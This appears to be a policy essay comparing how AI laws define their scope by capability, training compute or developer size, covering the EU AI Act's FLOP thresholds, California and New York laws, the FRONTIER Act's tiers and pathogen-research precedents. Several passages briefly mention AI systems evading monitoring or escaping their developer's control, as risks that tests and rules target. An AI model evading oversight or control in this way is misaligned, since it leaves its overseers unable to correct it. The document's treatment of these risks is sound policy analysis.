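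This preference fits Amodei's wider view that a pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. A compute cap stops a developer no matter how careful it has been, whereas Amodei's thresholds let it continue once its safeguards are good enough. A cap of 10^26 FLOP on a single run might also fail to slow any developer down. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in one run.

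The proposal suits Anthropic, which believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals and so might gain from rules that ignore compute. But since June 2026 Anthropic has also asked for the compute threshold in rules for large developers to be lowered to 10^25 FLOP, which would bring more of its own models into scope. Amodei's proposal also doesn't set scope purely by capability, because it would apply only to frontier companies and not to smaller ones.

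Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stricter measure, a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes this as AI that can exceed human capabilities, and Casar as AI "too powerful for humans to control".

These two descriptions would cover different models. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, so a definition based on exceeding humans has to specify the tasks and the margin. Whether a model meets a definition based on control depends partly on who is in charge of it. A laboratory with good monitoring might control a system that would escape from a careless one, so the same model could be legal at one laboratory and illegal at another.

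Precision matters more for a ban than for Amodei's thresholds. If an agency sets a threshold too low, a developer pays for safeguards it didn't need, but a ban defined too broadly ends harmless work altogether. Supporters of a ban can reply that safeguards are inadequate for a system nobody can control, and that "matching improvements in safety" is also vague and gives companies more room to argue. I think that reply is persuasive for the most extreme systems, but it doesn't give regulators a test they could apply to a model next year.

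A third approach is to set the threshold relative to humans. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Because the comparison is with people, the cut-off wouldn't rise each time a company released a better model. But this approach would need a scale that still worked above the human level, where human experts can no longer serve as examples of what each score means.

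### What a developer can know before training ends

The main objection to scope by capability is that, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes, developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. By then the training run is over, someone could steal the model, and staff may already be using it.

One reply is to test during training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and a rule could require tests on these at set intervals. The rule could also set an alarm level below the dangerous level of capability, so that the developer has time to add safeguards or stop. Tests on a pre-training checkpoint may understate what the finished model can do, so testers would have to give the checkpoint some post-training first.

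Another reply is to use forecasts, so that a rule covers a model once its developer has good reason to expect a dangerous ability, much as a builder needs a permit based on the plans. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* warned that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level. A drafter could also presume that once a developer has one model above a threshold, its next major model will be above it too. That would bring most leading developers into scope before their next training run begins, though it wouldn't help with a company's first dangerous model.

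In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says he wants developers to agree on shared limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better, and the logarithm of OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Developers can measure perplexity after pre-training and before reinforcement learning, when there is still time to act. But Pachocki grants that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. A regulator with a good forecast of the score may therefore still not know whether the model will be able to break into a power station.

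Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that a model's pre-training score helps to forecast its strength but sees three drawbacks in using the score as a limit, which 机器之心 describes. First, the score leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training score than its o3 model, yet o3 was clearly more capable on Anthropic's index, so a limit could have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through. Second, developers could make the score look worse with almost no harm to their business, since customers don't pay for it, but to look worse on capability tests they would have to make the product worse or lie. Third, a limit on pre-training might lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

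Kaplan would keep the score as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This seems sensible, because a forecast can justify a closer look at a training run, and the test results can then be used to decide which safeguards the model needs.

Neither checkpoints nor forecasts would bring in the university lab, because its own small model would show none of the dangerous abilities.

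## The case for scope by training compute

The main practical reason to define scope by training compute is that a developer knows roughly how many operations it plans to use before the run begins, when a regulator can still ask for precautions. At that point, the developer can't yet tell what the model will be able to do.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of setting scope by training compute. They consider it the most suitable measure currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight. Their argument starts from scaling laws, which link more compute to lower loss (the error in a model's predictions). Lower loss, in turn, tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage, partly because criminals have more use for it and partly because more people come to rely on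 it.

Compute is also convenient for a regulator. Engineers can calculate it as a single number from a model's specifications or from records of chip use. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check that number without seeing the model's design or training data. Because compute costs money, a high enough threshold exempts start-ups and academics. Heim and Koessler estimate that chips for the final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, using a rental price they describe as rather optimistic. The European Commission has cited an estimate of tens of millions of euros for 10^25.

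Heim and Koessler also think compute is hard to game. Under a rule based on test scores, a developer might train its model to do badly on the test while keeping it just as useful. A developer that cuts compute and changes nothing else gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. But a developer with better training methods can cut compute without weakening its model. Heim and Koessler consider this ordinary progress, not evasion. That may be fair to the developer, but the model still falls out of scope.

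### A filter for closer scrutiny

Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk, because the links from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk are all imperfect. They would use it only as a first filter to decide which models get a closer look. The safeguards a model needs would then depend on tests and risk assessments.

This follows from a more general principle in their paper, that the cruder a proxy is, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the duties attached to it should be. A developer that has to report and test a large but harmless model loses some time and money, but if the regulator bans the model because of its size, the public loses a useful product. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautionary safeguards above the threshold, if the developer can drop them once tests show they aren't needed.

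Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, even though crossing that threshold does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

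Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for a compute filter on grounds of cost. Without a filter, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that nobody has reason to suspect, and many start-ups couldn't afford it. Other filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release. This is a good argument against replacing compute with testing alone, but a weaker one against using compute alongside another cheap trigger.

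Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than catching a harmless one, though, because tests can correct the second error but a model below the threshold is never tested. Anyone who supports the filter therefore has reason to set the threshold fairly low. Heim and Koessler accept that a threshold below the frontier gives the widest margin of safety, but they warn that it is also the most likely to burden companies whose models turn out to be harmless.

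### How to calculate training compute

For a standard "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, engineers use an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the model's prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

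Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but about a third of the usual American threshold of 10^26.

Developers can also calculate the total from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Fifty thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about three weeks to train this model. Only the hardware method lets outsiders check a total, because it requires no knowledge of the model.

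The European Commission accepts either method in its guidelines, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer just over the limit could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

### Which operations count

The formula covers a single training run, but developers also fine-tune their models, train them with reinforcement learning and generate artificial training data. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, there is no agreed standard for what compute to count, and most estimates cover only the final pre-training run.

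Heim and Koessler propose that regulators count only the compute used in the pre-training run. The scaling laws behind their argument relate performance to pre-training compute. Recounting compute for every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden, especially as other companies do much of the fine-tuning. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the most extreme case they knew of among larger models. They acknowledge that improvements after pre-training can raise performance by as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and suggest that regulators could allow for future improvements by setting a lower threshold.

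Their advice is now dated because developers have come to rely much more on post-training, so a count of training compute that leaves it out misses a growing part of what makes a model capable.

The EU counts compute more broadly. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, although its guidelines make some large exceptions.

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
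|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer builds into the new one | Training a "parent" model that the new one learns to imitate |
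| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data |

Synthetic data is training data that a model generates. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 samples counts.

These choices can decide whether a model is in scope. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^24 for private synthetic data. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 under the Commission's method, which is over the EU limit, but 8 × 10^24 under Heim and Koessler's method, which is below it.

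The exception for parent models concerns distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability, but its training compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model.

The Commission leaves exploratory research out of a model's training compute because such research improves the model only through what people learn from it. The university lab's work on its new training method is research of this kind. If the company used the method to build a much stronger model, the lab's experiment would add nothing to the company's compute total. The lab's small model took 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, one-fiftieth of the lowest threshold in the Commission's guidelines.

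### The EU's compute thresholds

The Commission uses that lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. It chose this threshold because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. To qualify, the model must also be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

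The Commission calls this criterion "indicative", and its examples show that a model's capabilities may matter more than its training compute. A system trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion but isn't general-purpose, because it does one narrow task. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

The better-known threshold is in Article 51(2) of the AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. This figure was unchanged as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

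Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original is in the strictest tier, the guidelines presume that the modified model is too. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the one-third test does not apply to the original developer.

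Anyone who modifies a model without knowing its original training compute, and who can't estimate it, must instead use a third of the relevant EU threshold as the limit. For a model in the strictest tier, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, much lower than the limit for someone who knows or can estimate the original compute.

The Commission made the test relative to the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed limit, treating a covered model as new once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For a model originally trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the EU's limit of one third would be more than three times as high. Either limit would miss many dangerous changes. If fine-tuning typically takes around 1% of the original compute, a criminal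 who retrains a downloaded model to ignore its safeguards will stay far below one third. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its test, which it designed mainly for the future.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States had a compute threshold before the EU did. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to report on its security and test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

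The figure was meant for future models. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to exceed it.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the limit was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. A lower limit makes some sense because specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. But Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good guide to such tools, since researchers have established few scaling laws for them and data quality matters much more. At the rental price they assume, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which many university groups could afford, so a threshold that low no longer exempts small developers.

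### A presumption or a definition

Laws can give compute thresholds different legal effects. Under the AI Act, training compute above 10^25 FLOP is only evidence of high-impact capabilities, which the developer can try to rebut. The executive order used 10^26 as a definition, so a model above it had to be reported whether or not it was capable of anything dangerous.

Suppose a law defines the training runs it covers as those above 10^25 FLOP, rather than only presuming that such runs are covered. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could then avoid coverage only by finding an error in its arithmetic or making the run about a tenth smaller. Determining whether a run is covered takes little time or effort, and the answer is the same for every developer planning a run of that size.

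Under the EU's presumption, the developer has to notify the Commission but can argue at the same time that the model is not among the most advanced. It must supply evidence that clearly calls the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the limit, so a developer whose model is just over it has a better chance than one whose model used 5 × 10^25 operations. The Commission won't exempt a model for having good safeguards because, in its view, the model still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

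According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer's duties begin when its model meets the threshold and continue while the Commission considers the developer's argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the developer is notified. Ignoring the threshold is risky because, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

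Even after a successful argument, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model using the criteria in Annex XIII. It can also use those criteria to designate a model just below the 10^25 threshold, which would be out of scope if compute alone decided the matter.

Heim and Koessler's principle about crude proxies helps to explain the difference. The executive order mainly required reports, so including a harmless model by mistake would have placed little burden on its developer. The AI Act also requires developers to reduce risks and protect their models from theft, so a mistake burdens them more and they have a stronger case for an exit. But the exit requires the Commission to judge a model's capabilities, possibly before training has finished, and compute was supposed to avoid that difficulty.

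### Whether the number should rise or fall

Any fixed number goes out of date, and there are good arguments for moving it in either direction.

Better training methods are a reason to lower the compute threshold over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that improvements in language model algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take about 6 × 10^23 in three years, and a threshold still set at 10^25 will not cover a model trained with that amount.

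The growth of training runs is a reason to raise the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010. If that continues, the largest run in three years will use about 64 times as much compute as the largest run today. A threshold set at the level of today's largest run would then cover many models that are no longer exceptional.

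The amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so more small developers can afford to train models above any fixed threshold. But cheaper chips don't change how dangerous a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is. As Heim and Koessler point out, raising the threshold to spare those developers would therefore mean accepting more risk.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the rule's purpose. A threshold meant to address a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, should fall as training becomes more efficient, unless society gets better at defending itself. If the purpose is to oversee the newest and least understood models, the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. The AI Act fits the second purpose better, since the European Commission links systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point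 in time".

By that standard, 10^25 is probably too low. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

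Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds can be updated. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. That would avoid long delays, but only if developers disclosed their largest runs. As with a relative capability threshold, one enormous run could also take other companies' models out of scope.

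### Size and danger

The other objection of principle is that a large model can be harmless and a small one dangerous. The AI researcher Sara Hooker pressed this point in 2024, and Heim and Koessler largely accept it. They expect the second stage to filter out large, harmless models. For small, dangerous ones, they rely partly on other laws, and they suggest adding triggers such as capability tests or the number of users as compute becomes a worse guide to danger.

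Transformer gives a narrower reply, that new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so a threshold can catch them then even if it misses the smaller models that acquire them later. This is easier to defend, but it depends on where the threshold is. Anthropic has disclosed that some of its frontier models in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at that level, the usual one in America, would have missed them.

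To deal with models that gain their abilities in other ways, Transformer suggests counting the compute used in reinforcement learning, or even the compute a model uses to answer questions. It also suggests covering any model as capable as those above the threshold, which it admits is "a bit of a fudge". Someone would then have to test smaller models to find out whether they were in scope, and the threshold was meant to make those tests unnecessary.

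A regulator could instead use "effective compute", which accounts for better training methods by measuring how much compute a model would have needed without them. Heim and Koessler advise against this for now, because researchers don't agree on how to measure effective compute and a published figure could reveal a company's technical progress to its rivals.

Outsiders also check developers' compute figures less than they could. A developer near the limit has many honest-looking choices about what to count, even if Transformer is right that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. In November 2026 several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter that the EU's most demanding rules rest on what developers declare about themselves.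 They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A cloud provider can help confirm the total when a developer rents its chips, but a company that trains models in its own data centres has no such outside supplier.

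## The case for scope by the size of the developer

A rule that covers companies instead of models can avoid counting training compute. Large companies already keep accounts of what they earn and spend, and very few of them build the most capable models. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, put the number in the United States at five to ten. They want the law to cover all of those companies' activities that could cause a disaster.

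Their reason is that some serious risks don't come from any one model. Suppose the company with fifty thousand chips discovers a much better training method but guards it badly, and a hostile government steals it and uses it to build a powerful model. The company's models had nothing to do with the harm, so a rule about models wouldn't have applied. It also wouldn't apply to a company that fails to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

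Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models that might each look safe alone. One can carry out long tasks by itself but has no secret data about making biological weapons, while the other has some but is much weaker. A system can consist of hundreds of small models working in parallel, none of which took much compute to train. And if a developer uses an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the developer's staff and other software.

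The model for this approach is financial regulation. American law regulates medicines mainly one product at a time, which works because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes more dangerous after it goes on sale. A bank's products change quickly, and a failure in the bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so the law regulates many financial firms as institutions and treats large ones differently from small ones. AI developers resemble banks because they keep changing their models after release, and outsiders keep finding new ways to trick those models.

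The comparison is weaker for the trigger, because a bank's assets are a much better indicator of the damage it could do than an AI company's budget is.

Applying oversight to the developer as a whole avoids having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them and add software around them, so a rule that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much change is enough, as the European Commission did with its one-third test. Regulators can instead require regular reports on all the models the developer is training, storing or using.

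### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer wording, which they call illustrative, that covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the last calendar year or plans to in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models counts, so a company could spend $2 billion on software that processes insurance claims and stay out of scope. Including planned spending brings a newcomer into scope before it has trained anything.

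Proponents prefer a spending threshold partly because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models do, so a legislature would have to revise the threshold less often. Legislators who know little about machine learning can also understand a budget more easily than a training method. A high threshold exempts start-ups and lets a regulator with few technical staff concentrate on the companies that matter most.

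A spending threshold has another advantage over a capability threshold. If a dangerous test result brings a developer into scope, the developer has a reason not to run the test. A developer that meets a spending threshold is in scope whether or not it runs the test.

The paper allows for other versions, such as counting only what a company spends on compute. It also suggests a compromise in which one large training run brings a developer into scope, but the duties then apply to the whole company. American legislators have mostly chosen criteria that combine compute and money.

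### How state laws join compute to money

California's vetoed SB 1047 was an early attempt to set scope by developer size. It originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics pointed out that as compute got cheaper, the rule would gradually reach developers well behind the frontier, and an amendment added the condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assume, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the cost condition would have been the harder one to meet.

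Both conditions still applied to individual models. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released its o1 models, which work through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the small version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have been out of scope, although it beat many frontier models at coding.

California's next law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and uses revenue instead of training cost. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has enacted SB 315, the first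 state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. These were the only three state laws of this kind as of August 2026, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group.

Utah's HB 286 also combined thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

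Revenue is easy to check, but a developer earns none from a model until customers can use it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House, would cover a system only if training cost more than $100 million in computing and the operator earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model. That model had no customers, so it couldn't have met the revenue test.

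### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed size test so far is in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The test first defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or begun to. The text as introduced prints the limit as "10✖26", which literally means 260, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives the intended figure.

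Money then sorts these developers into tiers.

| Tier | Model above 10^26 | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained or begun | Any | Any |
| Large frontier developer | Trained or begun | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Trained or begun | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer's total includes its affiliates' money, and the 36-month period moves forward on the first day of each month. All frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish a report when they release a model. Large developers must also have a public safety framework, undergo an annual audit and register with the government. Very large developers must do all of this and undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

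The thresholds are lower than they look because the totals cover three years. A billion dollars over 36 months is about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. Fifty million dollars in revenue is about $17 million a year, so the revenue test exempts few companies other than those with very little revenue. The sponsors' June draft set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

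The bill counts money paid or owed for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. Payments count whether accountants treat them as expenses or investments, so a company can't stay below the threshold by spreading the cost of its training chips over several years. But a company that uses the same chips to train models and serve customers still has to decide how much of the cost belongs to training. One odd effect of counting evaluation is that a developer that has spent $990 million could enter the large tier by spending another $10 million on safety tests.

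The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

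- provide help that isn't publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out risks from information already publicly available in much the same form outside an AI model, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from harm to which the model didn't materially contribute. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

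The definition determines which risks developers already in scope should look for, not who is in scope. Scope depends on training compute, so a developer with a harmless model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, while one with a dangerous model at 10^24 is not.

Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing a Politico report, says that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would let stricter state laws stand and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. If the bill doesn't pass before a new Congress convenes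 on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

### Four invented developers

Four example companies make the tiers easier to judge. Suppose each earns and spends its money evenly over the three years, and spends its whole AI budget on general-purpose models.

| Developer | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Largest model | Tier under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $30 million | $6 billion | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developer |
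| Birch | $150 billion | $15 billion | 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Out of scope |
| Cedar | $900 million | $2.4 billion | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Large |
| Dogwood | $60 billion | $90 billion | 10^27 FLOP | Very large |

Alder is funded by investors and has hardly any customers. It has spent six times what the large tier requires, but its revenue is $20 million too low to qualify. If it uses its model only internally, it doesn't have to publish a release report or send the government the regular summaries of internal risks that large developers must send. It would mainly have to report serious incidents. That is a poor result for a rule based on size, because the danger from a company like Alder comes from what it does before it sells anything.

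A test based on market value would probably cover Alder. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require congressional approval for AI companies valued at $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast. But valuations can change quickly with investors' opinions, so a company might move in and out of scope without changing what it does.

Birch is rich enough for the top tier but has no duties, because its model falls 2% short of the compute threshold. If Birch fine-tunes the model with another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26 and Birch moves straight into the very large tier.

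Even Dogwood isn't in scope for everything it does. The bill requires Dogwood's safety framework to cover each of its frontier models, but a smaller model doesn't count as one, however rich its developer is. The bill therefore uses a developer's size mostly to decide how much it must do, and compute to decide which of its models the requirements apply to. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example of two models that are dangerous only in combination, and such a combination could still escape oversight if one of the models is small.

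Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if the developer also has more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models take less compute to train.

This proposal covers Alder and Birch, which spend $2 billion and $5 billion a year, as well as Dogwood. It leaves out Cedar, which earns $300 million a year and spends $800 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger gives the same results, while California's law puts only Dogwood in its upper tier. Anthropic's "or" is better than the FRONTIER Act's "and" at catching companies before they have anything to sell, but the FRONTIER Act is better at reaching a growing company like Cedar, which already has a very large model.

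### Small developers with dangerous models

All of these rules exclude the university lab and a small biology company whose model could help someone design a virus. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could become a serious gap. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for a few rich companies won't be enough.

They reply that a rule based on the developer's size would still be necessary, because the most advanced developers will go on creating unique risks that society needs to learn about early. If the dangerous models came from a manageable number of smaller companies, a legislature could write a second rule for those companies. They doubt that the number would stay manageable for long, and they admit they have no very good answer once it doesn't. Strict limits on who may possess or use a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work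 without international cooperation. They put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

According to Caputo (2025), a focus on large companies made sense while progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, which regulators could track, but there is increasing evidence that this period is ending.

A spending test should work better than a compute threshold when a company moves money from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or to thousands of small experiments, because the company's total budget still includes that work. But the test would miss a newcomer that copies the result cheaply, for instance by training a small model on a larger one's answers.

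### Whether size tests protect incumbents

Critics can argue that a size test burdens the leading companies if a close rival avoids the same costs, as Birch would under the FRONTIER Act. They can also argue that it protects those companies if they help write rules that suit them. The reporter Rebecca Kern, cited by Broadband Breakfast, says Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. For that reason, she expects federal legislation modelled on those laws to meet less resistance from industry. A start-up about to cross a threshold may also find audits and registration harder to manage than companies that have done them for years.

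Supporters reply that a size test exempts small companies. Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, describes its targets as "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful AI, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. This is a good answer to the charge that the rule keeps newcomers out, because a newcomer has no duties until it has trained a very large model, and only the lightest ones until it has also spent $1 billion. A developer that enters a higher tier gets at least 90 days to meet the main new duties.

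Scope by developer size is a weaker answer to the worry about industry influence. A rule that applies to ten companies gives those ten a strong reason to lobby over its details, and the public may not follow closely. An article in Lawfare proposes a self-regulatory body for AI, like those in finance, whose rules would bind all frontier developers. It argues that carefully designing the body's governance and its relationship with a supervising agency can limit the industry's control.

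### Who counts as part of the company

Any size test depends on which companies' money is counted. A developer could put its research in one company and its sales in another, so that neither exceeds the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates to prevent this, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary".

Suppose Elm Holdings earns $100 billion over three years and directly owns Elm Research, which spends $12 billion on AI, earns $20 million and trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. If the two count together, Elm Research is a very large frontier developer. But on a literal reading, they aren't affiliates because there is no intermediary between them, and Elm Research's low revenue puts it in the bottom tier. A court might well reject that reading, since it would defeat the purpose of counting affiliates, but Congress could remove the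 doubt by adding the words "directly or". The bill also doesn't specify how much ownership amounts to control, which matters when a cloud company owns a third of an AI developer and supplies most of its chips.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law can handle such tricks. Courts can already look behind a company that exists only to avoid liability, labour law can treat closely linked businesses as one employer, and banking regulators have tests for common control. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to split one up would also be hard to hide.

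The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring large, privately held developers to file a statement naming everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. But only a developer that already counts as large has to file one, so Elm Research could avoid naming its owner by claiming to be small.

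## What pathogen research rules show about fixed lists and outcome tests

Officials have had to compromise between what matters and what can be measured for much longer in pathogen research than in AI. Over fifty years, US officials have used two main methods. A fixed list of organisms, toxins or quantities covers anyone who works with a listed item. An outcome test requires somebody to judge what an experiment is likely to produce. Most American rules have combined the two. The balance between them has changed several times, and in July 2026 the government dropped its list altogether.

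### Review tiers and the ten-litre rule

In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research, which used a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for this research the following year, and a much-revised version still applies.

The NIH Guidelines sort experiments by who must approve them. The NIH director must approve an experiment that deliberately gives a microbe resistance to a drug, if the microbe isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make a disease harder to control. NIH staff must approve the cloning of genes for the most potent toxins. A local board, the Institutional Biosafety Committee, must approve most genetic engineering of organisms that cause human disease. For less risky work, the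 researcher only has to notify the committee when starting, and the safest experiments are exempt.

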